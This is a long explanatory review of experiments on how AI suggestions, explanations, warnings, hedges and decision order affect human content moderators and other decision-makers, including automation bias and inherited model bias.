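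Explanations that the researchers wrote raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 points on the harmless ones that looked toxic. Explanations from GPT-3.5 helped much less. The paper reports a gain of 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts, though other figures in it imply no gain. GPT-3.5 explained only six of those ten posts correctly. It wrongly explained one of them as harmless, and 39.8% of people who saw that explanation gave the right answer, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation. Its explanation of a post with a stereotype about transgender people raised accuracy by 20.5 points.

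Current models would make fewer such mistakes than GPT-3.5, but their remaining mistakes may be more convincing because the models write better. Explanations of either kind also added about four seconds to the median of 10.6 seconds per post. Naming only the targeted group added just as much time, and more people found the task mentally demanding with only the group named than with full explanations (56% against 41%).

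In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 explain both why each of 100 tweets was hateful and why it was not, so that one explanation for each tweet supported the wrong answer. They then surveyed 2,400 people in the United States. The explanations led people to misjudge roughly 20% of the tweets.

The survey also suggests that such explanations are more persuasive when they argue for removal. For hateful tweets, people found the correct explanation much more persuasive than the wrong one, with average ratings of 3.60 and 2.33 out of 5. For harmless tweets, the wrong explanation, which called the tweet hateful, was more persuasive, at 3.37 against 3.03. When the prompt asked GPT-3 to reason step by step, the two explanations for harmless tweets were almost equally persuasive. A moderator who sees only an argument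 for removal could therefore easily accept it for a harmless post.

Wang and colleagues report that showing both explanations side by side could reduce the risk of misleading people, which supports Miller's approach. The effects of the two explanations may partly cancel out. In the merchant disputes that Li and colleagues studied, showing reasons for both parties had no significant effect on judgements. Showing both sides could still bias moderators towards removal if the model produces a stronger argument for it.

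The best evidence against these worries comes from a study of professional moderators. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, had 25 experienced Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with labels on the exact words at issue, such as "target" or "dehumanising comparison". To imitate a model's mistakes, the researchers included harmless posts presented as violations (10%) and violations with a wrong explanation (10%).

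Labelled words made the moderators 1.34 seconds (7.4%) faster per post, while the general policy text didn't affect their speed. Neither changed accuracy significantly, even on the harmless posts or on those with wrong explanations. In a survey afterwards, 60% of the moderators said they had consistently used the labelled words, but only 8% said the same of the policy text. So evidence on a moderation screen should probably refer to particular words, which a moderator can check quickly.

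This result suggests that explanations mislead trained staff less easily than studies of crowdworkers imply. Each design produced about 2,000 judgements of harmless posts, so the researchers would probably have seen a large effect on those judgements. But they measured accuracy against crowdworkers' labels and did not report errors by dialect or targeted group. Experienced moderators may reject a wrong explanation of a familiar insult but accept a wrong explanation of a post in a dialect they do not know. A team could check this by adding wrong explanations to test posts from each group and comparing how often its moderators accept them.

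### Feedback that argues against the writer

An AI system can also wait until a person has formed a view and then argue against it. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, tested this in an experiment modelled on Community Notes, the system on X in which users write short notes to add context to misleading posts. They asked 893 Democrats and Republicans to write a note about one of 40 political posts. GPT-4 then produced one of three kinds of feedback:

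- *supportive* feedback, which backed the note and added arguments for it;
- *neutral* feedback, which only rephrased the note;
- *argumentative* feedback, which made the case against it.

The writers then revised their notes, and 1,354 other people rated how helpful the first and final versions were. About half of the writers were told that a human expert had written the feedback, but this made no significant difference to how much of it they used.

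Mohammadi and Yasseri conclude that argumentative feedback produced the largest improvements, but that holds only in an analysis that accounts for how much of the feedback each writer used. In the simple comparison, which appears in the paper's supplement, argumentative feedback did worse than neutral feedback, lowering the odds of a better outcome by about 47% in Democrats' ratings and 28% in Republicans' ratings. Supportive feedback did not differ significantly from neutral feedback.

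The analysis of writers who used the feedback is weak evidence that it helped. Writers chose how much to use, so those who engaged with counterarguments may have been more careful to begin with. The link between using feedback and improving was also not significantly stronger for argumentative than for neutral feedback (p = 0.53 for Democrats' ratings and 0.17 for Republicans').

Another problem is that Mohammadi and Yasseri measured how much writers used the feedback by calculating how similar it was to the final note. Neutral feedback restated the writer's own note, so a writer who changed nothing could still score highly. With argumentative feedback, a writer who answered an objection well could score lower than one who copied its wording.

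The simple comparison matters most for a site that wants better notes, because the site can choose which feedback to send but cannot make people use it well. The results do not justify sending counterarguments to every writer. They also concern notes, in which writers can answer an objection. A moderator choosing between "keep" and "remove" can only stick with the decision or reverse it, and an argument against a correct decision might cause a mistake. The ratings measured helpfulness, so the experiment does not show whether the notes became more accurate.

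### AI that argues the opposite case in a group

Some sites send difficult posts to a panel, whose members may agree too quickly. A traditional remedy is a *devil's advocate*, someone who argues against the group's preferred answer whatever they believe. People often do this half-heartedly and may worry about annoying their colleagues. A language model could take the role instead, since it has no standing in the group to lose.

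*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with a deliberately biased model, whose training data excluded Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult offences. In the experiment, the model was right in 37.5% of cases involving such defendants and 62.5% of the others. People in 120 small groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend, first alone and then after seeing the model's prediction and discussing the case.

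Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, GPT-3.5 played that role, arguing against either the model's prediction or the majority's first opinion. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined in throughout the discussion. Only the version that argued against the model's prediction throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy. The gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations, and could easily be chance given the p value of 0.047 and so many comparisons.

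However, the gain came mainly from the kinds of defendant that the model had seen in training. No version of the devil's advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed the model's wrong predictions, either overall or for Black defendants, whom the model had not been trained on. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the devil's advocate might do better with information about the model's training data. In moderation, that could mean giving it the model's measured error rates for each dialect or targeted group, so that it objects most strongly where the model is least reliable.

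People rated the versions of the devil's advocate that joined in throughout as more collaborative and higher quality than those that only posted criticisms at the start. But people with the most successful version rated their own performance lowest, and they found their teammates' information less useful than people without a devil's advocate did. Some groups began to ignore it when it repeated itself. A team that judged this design by its moderators' ratings of their own performance might drop it even if it improved their decisions.

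Counterarguments may be more useful to a member who already disagrees. In interviews for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said the AI's objections had made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another doubted that the extra effort was worthwhile if the group reached the same decision anyway. When only one panel member understands a post's dialect, supporting that member could matter more than a general challenge to the majority.

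A newer experiment found a much larger benefit from an AI system that did more than object. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three people a hiring decision in which each member knew some facts that the others did not. GPT-5 followed the discussion without knowing the facts or the right answer. When it seemed useful, it summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak or argued for an alternative. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups with this help and 32.6% without it.

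Córdova and colleagues did not test the three kinds of help separately, so the counterarguments may have contributed little. The task also depended on people sharing facts that others in the group lacked, whereas moderation panel members usually see the same post. The result is most relevant when one member knows something the others don't, such as how a community uses a slur. In that case, asking a quiet member to speak may help more than arguing against the majority.

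## Wording suggestions and warnings

A site that keeps a single AI suggestion can still change how it is worded. The suggestion can be *prescriptive advice*, which names an action, such as "remove this post", or *descriptive advice*, which only reports a feature, such as "possible threat", and leaves the action to the moderator. The site can also warn moderators that the AI makes mistakes, word the suggestion less confidently, or phrase it as a question. These changes are easy to make, but the experiments on them used health care tasks and laboratory puzzles, not moderation.

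### Naming an action or reporting a feature

The main evidence on this choice is a web experiment about mental health emergencies. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, recruited 438 clinicians from the United States and Canada and 516 non-experts. Each person read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, all about a man in distress, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it said he was Muslim or did not mention religion.

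One group worked without AI. The other four saw advice from a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either prescriptive ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or descriptive ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). In the descriptive version, no flag appeared when the model favoured medical help.

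The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, where 1 means no difference and an asterisk marks p ≤ 0.05. The first four rows compare African-American men with white men, and Muslim men with men whose religion was not mentioned. The last two rows compare calls where the model suggested the police, through a recommendation or a flag, with the other calls.

| | No AI | Action, unbiased model | Action, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
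|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.54* | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.49* | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.55* | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.72* | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Clinicians, model suggested police | – | 2.74* | 2.82* | 1.57* | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, model suggested police | – | 2.87* | 3.82* | 1.18 | 0.99 |

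Neither clinicians nor non-experts showed bias without AI, but both did when the biased model gave them prescriptive advice. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African-American men. Flags from the same model produced no significant disparity.

That contrast alone does not prove that the wording made the difference, but the published confidence intervals allow a rough direct comparison. For Muslim men, the disparity was clearly smaller with flags than with recommendations (p ≈ 0.03 for clinicians and 0.003 for non-experts). For African-American men, the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25 for clinicians and 0.07 for non-experts).

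People also make less use of good advice when it comes as a flag. When the unbiased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of calling them were 2.74 times as high as when it did not. When it raised a flag, the odds were only 1.57 times as high. Non-experts hardly responded to flags. As in the worked example with groups A and B, following the AI less often reduces both the effect of its bias and its benefit.

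Ideally, people would ignore bad flags and follow good ones. The clinicians may have done so, since they responded to flags from the unbiased model but not the biased one. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If a moderation model is biased only against posts in one dialect, people might not notice the bias, because most of its flags would look sensible.

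Participants showed no bias to begin with, so the experiment does not show that flags correct a person's own bias. A moderator who already removes too many posts in one dialect might well keep doing so even with flags. Adam and colleagues also note that the summaries stated race and religion openly, and that a name or an accent might have brought out biases that these descriptions did not.

There appears to be no published direct replication, though the word-puzzle experiment by Benk and Miller points weakly in the same direction.

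Descriptive advice is not neutral either. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024), a philosophical paper on responsibility for AI-assisted decisions, gives the example of a model that classes a mole as "potentially cancerous". The doctor can remove the mole, watch it or leave it alone, but the model's developers have already made value judgements in choosing its categories and data. Moderators often have less freedom. If the policy is to remove every threat, labelling a post a "possible threat" comes close to telling the moderator to remove it. A flag such as "contains the phrase 'I'll kill you'" leaves more of the judgement to the moderator, unless the interface preselects "remove".

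### Stating how often the AI is wrong

A site that wants to keep recommendations can add a warning. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, using the tissue-sample task from their earlier experiments. People again worked first with an AI that was always wrong about one mixture of cells, then without it.

In Experiment 1, 175 students read that the AI helps doctors classify samples. One group also read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, and another read that 80% were correct. In Experiment 2, half of 198 people recruited online read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Experiment 3 repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows what share of the samples with the affected mixture each group misclassified.

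| Experiment | What people read | First phase | Second phase (AI off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No error rate | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy, but Experiment 1 gives only weak support for this. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The "20% wrong" group did better than the group given no error rate, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Once the AI was off, the three groups did not differ significantly.

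Knowing the AI's true error rate does not seem to protect people from following its bad advice. The AI was wrong 16.7% of the time. The group given no rate made the closest estimate, 22%, but followed the most bad advice. The group told the AI was "80% correct" estimated 35%.

The general warning roughly halved errors in Experiment 2 but made little difference in Experiment 3 while the AI was on. In the two experiments combined, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. In Experiment 3, people who had both the warning and the AI still made eight times as many errors as people without the AI.

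Vicente and Matute conclude from the second phase of Experiment 3 that the warning reduced inherited bias, which persists after people stop using the AI. They note that the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group did. But the warned group's error rate of 15% is exactly halfway between the other two groups' rates, and it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group's either. A warning probably helps a little, but a site should not rely on it as its main protection against a biased model.

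These experiments also show little about the harm a warning can do, because the task was so easy that people who distrusted the AI's correct advice would usually have been right anyway. Moderators who reject correct suggestions about difficult posts may be less likely to reach the right decision on their own. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study by Aimen Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. A site should therefore revise its warnings whenever it changes its model.

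It also matters which error rate a warning gives. Suppose 2.4% of posts break the rules, and an AI catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It is right about 95% of posts, yet 68% of its suggestions to remove are wrong, because harmless posts are far more common. Telling moderators that the AI is "95% accurate" would badly mislead them about its suggestions to remove. They need to know how often a suggestion like the one on the screen is wrong, for example a suggestion to remove a post that contains a reclaimed slur. None of Vicente and Matute's warnings identified where the AI went wrong, so a more specific warning may work better than their results suggest.

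A warning that stays on the screen may work better than one that people read once. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a permanent disclaimer with two other changes to a language model's advice: highlighting words the model was unsure of, and implying the answer without stating it. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the 400 participants answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated numbers from images. The disclaimer helped people most in judging when to rely on the advice, though only on the logic questions, and it did not significantly slow them down. The other two changes made people follow bad advice less, but took more time and did not make people better overall at judging when to rely on the advice.

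In that experiment, people's confidence generally rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had made the right choice. Asking moderators whether they feel surer of their decisions is therefore a poor way to judge a warning.

### Expressing doubt

Unlike a warning about every suggestion, a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" can apply to just one. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 crowdworkers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search online for the answers. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Some saw a first-person hedge like "I'm not sure, but it seems" on half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, while others saw an impersonal one like "It's not clear, but".

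| What people saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges significantly improved overall accuracy compared with no hedges, and impersonal hedges did not. However, the two kinds did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that the first person matters. With either kind, people still did much worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong.

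Random hedges helped here partly because the AI was wrong half the time, so almost any extra caution was worthwhile. Among people who saw impersonal hedges, a hedge on a wrong answer raised the share who got the question right from 33% to 48%, but a hedge on a correct answer lowered it from 95% to 83%. If those effects stayed the same, hedging would improve accuracy only where the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. Few suggestions in an ordinary moderation queue are probably that unreliable, so a site should hedge only where its own tests show that the model often errs.

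The model's own confidence is not enough to decide where to put hedges, because its confident mistakes about a group would have no hedge. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people who saw impersonal hedges on other answers were right 32.8% of the time, almost the same as the 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. People who saw first-person hedges were right 43.6% of the time, which suggests that they became warier of the system as a whole. They were also less willing to use it in future.

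Hedging whole answers may be safer than marking individual words as uncertain. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on how finely to show a language model's uncertainty. Marking words made people agree with the AI more but did not help them find its errors. This conflicts with *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, where highlighting uncertain words made people follow bad advice less. In the 2026 experiment, showing uncertainty for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their final answers. Showing uncertainty about the relations within an answer made people click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they trusted the uncertainty display. A moderator might similarly skip the earlier messages in a conversation because the screen marks nothing as doubtful.

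### Asking a question

An AI system can also phrase what it has noticed as a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. People recognised flawed statements better when the AI asked a question about the reasoning than when it gave no feedback or explained what was wrong, even though the explanations came from a system that was always correct.

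That study shows that a question can help people reason, but it doesn't show that questions protect people from a biased model. *Engaging with AI* (2025) comes closer to testing this, because its AI was sometimes wrong. After the AI began to ask reflective questions, people followed its correct suggestions more often and its wrong ones less often. But they still tended to follow it when it was wrong. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, since the questions came in a later phase of the experiment.

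A question can convey a model's bias as easily as a flag can. "Is this writer threatening someone?" draws attention to one reading of the post, and a model that misreads a dialect will generate that question too often for posts in that dialect. A question that names both readings, such as "Is this a threat or a joke between friends?", is probably safer. It also takes longer to answer than a flag takes to read, so it suits doubtful posts better than the whole queue.

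### One suggestion reworded

Suppose a user tells a friend, "Spoil the finale and I'll kill you." The model often mistakes jokes like this for threats when they are written in the user's dialect, so it suggests "Remove this post." The site could reword the suggestion in four ways.

| New wording | Expected change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Contains the phrase 'I'll kill you'." | Moderators follow the model less, so less of its bias reaches the decision, but they also make less use of its correct advice | Adam and colleagues: one experiment with clinicians and non-experts; the difference between wordings is clearer for religion than for race |
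| "Remove this post. About 4 in 10 suggestions like this are wrong." | Perhaps somewhat fewer wrongful removals | Vicente and Matute: mixed results, and no test of an error rate for one kind of case |
| "I'm not sure, but I'd remove this post." | Moderators catch more of the model's mistakes, but reject some correct suggestions | Kim and colleagues: medical questions, with an AI that was wrong half the time |
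| "Is this a threat or a joke between friends?" | Moderators think more about the context and take longer | Danry and colleagues and *Engaging with AI*: better reasoning and better use of advice, but no test with a model biased against a social group |

The flag is the best wording to try first, because only Adam and colleagues tested their wording with a model biased by race and religion. The trial should include rule-breaking posts that the model does not flag, because moderators may take a missing flag as a sign that a post is harmless. If the model overlooks insults to women, moderators could then miss a larger share of those posts, even as wrongful removals fall.

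## Asking for the moderator's judgement before or after the suggestion

A site also chooses when a suggestion appears. Usually it appears with the post, so the moderator knows the AI's answer while reading. The site could instead ask for the moderator's own answer first, show the suggestion only on request, or hold it back for a few seconds.

| Order | Likely effect on anchoring | Record it leaves |
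|---|---|---|
| Suggestion first | Strongest, because the moderator reads the post with the AI's answer in view | The AI's answer and the final decision |
| Judgement first, then a chance to revise | None on the first answer, though the suggestion can still sway the revision | Both of the moderator's answers and the AI's |
| Suggestion on request | None unless the moderator asks | Which posts the moderator asked about, and unaided decisions on the rest |
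| Suggestion after a delay | Weaker, if the moderator uses the delay to think | The AI's answer and the final decision |

Asking moderators to judge a post before they see the AI's suggestion prevents them from anchoring on that suggestion, but it may not stop them from gradually inheriting the AI's bias. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, even the judgements participants made before seeing the AI's answer drifted towards the AI's bias.

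Recording the moderator's first answer also lets a team see how a suggestion changed the decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four outcomes when the person and the AI disagree. A person who was right can keep that answer or give it up (over-reliance), and a person who was wrong can accept the AI's correction or refuse it. When the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the advice mattered. For each group's posts, a team can then count how often moderators who disagree with the AI switch to its answer. In the worked example with groups A and B, this number, *w*, was an assumption.

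### Judging defendants before or after a wrong assessment

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared the first two orders in experiments about criminal cases. The experiments imitated RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials confirm or modify its ratings, and reportedly disagree with them only 3.2% of the time.

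In Experiment 1, 150 people in Spain read three cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. One group saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement with the rating off the screen. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. The table shows how many people were right about the third defendant.

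| | AI first | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, rating off the screen | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Decision with the rating on the screen | 34.2% | 43.2% |

The difference in the first row is very unlikely to be chance, but the difference in the second row could easily be chance (p = 0.26). People who judged first gave better answers until they saw the wrong rating, and then lost most of their advantage.

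Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first and 15 of the 76 who saw the AI's rating first adopted the wrong rating outright. The published figures imply that another 32 and 35 people in these groups, respectively, chose "medium" probability of guilt, which counted as a mistake. The rating seems to have made people unsure more often than it convinced them. A moderator who can only keep or remove a post has no middle option, so the experiment doesn't show how many moderators would reverse a correct decision.

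Experiment 2 used clearer statements and nine cases, three of them with wrong ratings. The 260 participants judged the probability of guilt from 0 (low) to 100 (high). When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first averaged 18.1 and those who had seen the rating averaged 28.2. When the statements pointed to guilt but the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. With the rating on the screen, 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others were right in all three cases, so the two groups again did about equally well.

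Withholding correct advice made people less accurate in Experiment 1. Of those who had seen the AI's ratings, 63.2% were right about both of the first two defendants, compared with 35.1% of those who had not yet seen them. Experiment 2 showed no significant difference of this kind.

These participants were not professionals, and the AI's mistakes were unrelated to race or any other social group. Even so, the results suggest that a site gains little from asking for a first judgement if the same person then revises it alone. Agudo and colleagues propose that the AI should check the human's decision and that someone else should settle disagreements. Berger (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a similar arrangement on ten datasets, with a second person breaking ties. This arrangement outperformed showing people the AI's advice on all ten.

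### Steps that make people think first

Asking for a first answer is an example of *cognitive forcing*, adding a step that makes people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to catch hasty diagnoses. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with 199 crowdworkers. People saw photos of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, and named the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw the suggestions immediately, while others first had to click a button, give their own answer or wait 30 seconds.

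When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time without a forcing step and 48% with one. Forcing steps raised the rate at which people found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people without any AI found it 49% of the time. The three forcing steps (a first judgement, a delay and a button) did not differ significantly, so the study gives no reason to prefer a first judgement.

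Forcing steps barely changed overall accuracy in finding the ingredient (56% without one and 57% with one). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that forcing steps lowered accuracy on the other three quarters from about 72% to 67%, as people rejected some good advice along with the bad.

Buçinca and colleagues report that the forcing steps helped most among people with a high *need for cognition*, people who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the steps raised the share of this group who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the share who chose the right ingredient, whatever the replacement, rose from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second, so the difference in how much the steps helped each group may be small.

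People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who best resisted wrong advice tended to trust and like their system less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off and warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. A review, *Who Does What?*, notes that some researchers have found that forcing steps make automation bias worse. A team should therefore test such a step on its own moderators before relying on it.

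### Extra work and time pressure

Moderators may also accept a suggestion because rejecting it takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Everyone saw the AI's figure first and marked it correct or incorrect. Half also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's.

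People who had this extra work missed more of the AI's mistakes but rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher overall (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

In moderation, the balance between these errors matters more than the average. If a site asks for a written reason only when a moderator rejects a suggestion to remove a post, moderators would probably approve more wrongful removals, mostly affecting the groups that the model wrongly flags most often. The site could instead ask for equal effort for either decision. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the AI's answers and another correct them.

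Among the 1,230 participants who had answered an earlier survey, those more sceptical of AI caught more of its mistakes and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes to AI at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways. Still, a team that lets only its keenest AI users check suggestions may miss more errors. Neither a bonus for the most accurate 10% nor a run of three AI mistakes at the start made a clear difference.

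The kind of mistake made a large difference to how often people caught it. They caught 82% of miscopied figures but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules to spot. Mistakes about a hate speech policy are probably more like the second kind. Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's answers, so the experiment does not show how well people would have done alone.

Time pressure can make people rely on a suggestion more. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown, which is close to the pace at which crowdworkers judged posts in the BIASX study.

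When the experts used the AI, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with one. But in 38 of 560 assisted judgements (7%), an expert whose earlier estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing switched to the wrong side, and the AI's estimate was also on the wrong side. In another 29, an expert switched from the wrong side to the correct one, and the AI's estimate was also on the correct side.

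These harmful reversals were as common with the countdown as without it (19 each), but their average error was larger with it, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues also modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.41 with no countdown and 0.48 with one. Experts with more years of experience relied on the AI less.

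Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some reversals may reflect experts' inconsistency. The weights may also overstate the AI's influence, because experts who looked at an image again would tend to agree with a fairly accurate AI even if they never saw its answer. The researchers acknowledge that a countdown differs from the pressure of a long queue. If the result carries over, moderators will rely on suggestions most when the queue is fast, which is also when they have the least time to make their own judgement first.

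### Sticking to the first answer

A moderator who has committed to an answer may ignore good advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found signs of this among 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers with the image, and eight gave their own answers first. Those eight later changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of their initial disagreements with the AI. When they reported something the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group.

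Participants who judged first followed the AI's advice less often, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings that radiologists dispute least, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the other group. The AI was right about 94% of all findings, so even a small loss of accuracy when it was right could cancel the gain when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who judged first and 91% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

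Other studies support the objection. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of user reviews often did not change people's opinions if they had read the reviews first.

But people don't always stick to their first answer. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made their own forecast first and still gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.55 to 0.65 in their final forecast. Moderators may find it harder to change their answer, because they have to reverse a decision, whereas a forecaster can move part of the way towards the advice. When the moderator and the AI disagree, sending the case to a colleague who has not yet taken a position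 avoids this problem.

### What a first judgement costs

Suppose a team reviews 5,000 posts a day and spends 18 seconds on each with the suggestion in view, roughly the pace of the Snapchat moderators whom Calabrese and colleagues studied. That is 25 hours of work. Suppose also that moderators take 4 seconds longer without the suggestion, disagree with the AI on 15% of posts, and need 10 seconds to reconsider each of those. If the software shows the suggestion only after a disagreement, the extra time per post is:

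4 + 0.15 × 10 = 5.5 seconds

| Design | Extra work per day |
|---|---|
| First judgement on every post, suggestion shown only after a disagreement | 7.6 hours |
| First judgement on every post, suggestion always shown (3 seconds to read one that agrees) | 11.2 hours |
| First judgement on 500 selected posts, with disagreement on 30% of them | 1 hour |
| Compulsory 30-second wait on every post, during which the moderator reads it | At least 16.7 hours |

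If each moderator reviews for six hours per shift, the first design needs about 1.3 more moderators than the original 4.2. The 4 seconds are a guess, and each additional second per post would add 1.4 hours of reviewing a day, so a team should time its own moderators. Fogliato and colleagues found almost no difference in average time per X-ray (189 and 191 seconds), but their sample was so small that the true difference could be more than a minute.

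Few teams could justify spending 7.6 hours a day on a step that may hardly change final decisions. An hour a day is easier to justify for appeals, account bans and disputes between users, where mistakes do more harm. Asking for the moderator's judgement first also makes sense for types of post on which tests show that moderators and the AI make different mistakes, such as hate speech in a dialect that only some of the team know. The team should choose these types by measured error rates, not by the model's confidence. Where the AI is almost always right, as it may be with obvious spam, asking moderators to judge first would waste their time.

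Asking for a first judgement on a small random sample of the rest of the queue is also worth the extra time. At 5.5 seconds each, 100 posts a day would add about nine minutes, and over several months the judgements would show whose posts moderators change their minds about after seeing the AI's answer.

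## When a moderator should override the AI

A moderator who disagrees with the AI about a post can accept its suggestion or *override* it by making a different final decision. A good override requires a reason to think the AI is wrong about that particular post. Whether to override also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### Grounds for an override

The moderator may know something the model did not see. A model that receives only the text of a post cannot take account of an attached picture, earlier messages in the conversation or an old friendship between two users. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied college advisers in Georgia who worked with software that flagged struggling students. The advisers' notes mentioned money problems and personal circumstances the software had no data on. The researchers estimate that about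 two thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on such knowledge, although their statistical test cannot prove it.

The post may also be of a kind that the model often gets wrong, such as one with a reclaimed slur. Moderators can rely on this ground only if the team measures the model's errors by type of post and tells them the results. Experienced staff sometimes notice errors without such help. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a child welfare tool show staff wrong risk scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined what the staff did. They were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval, according to a summary by Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

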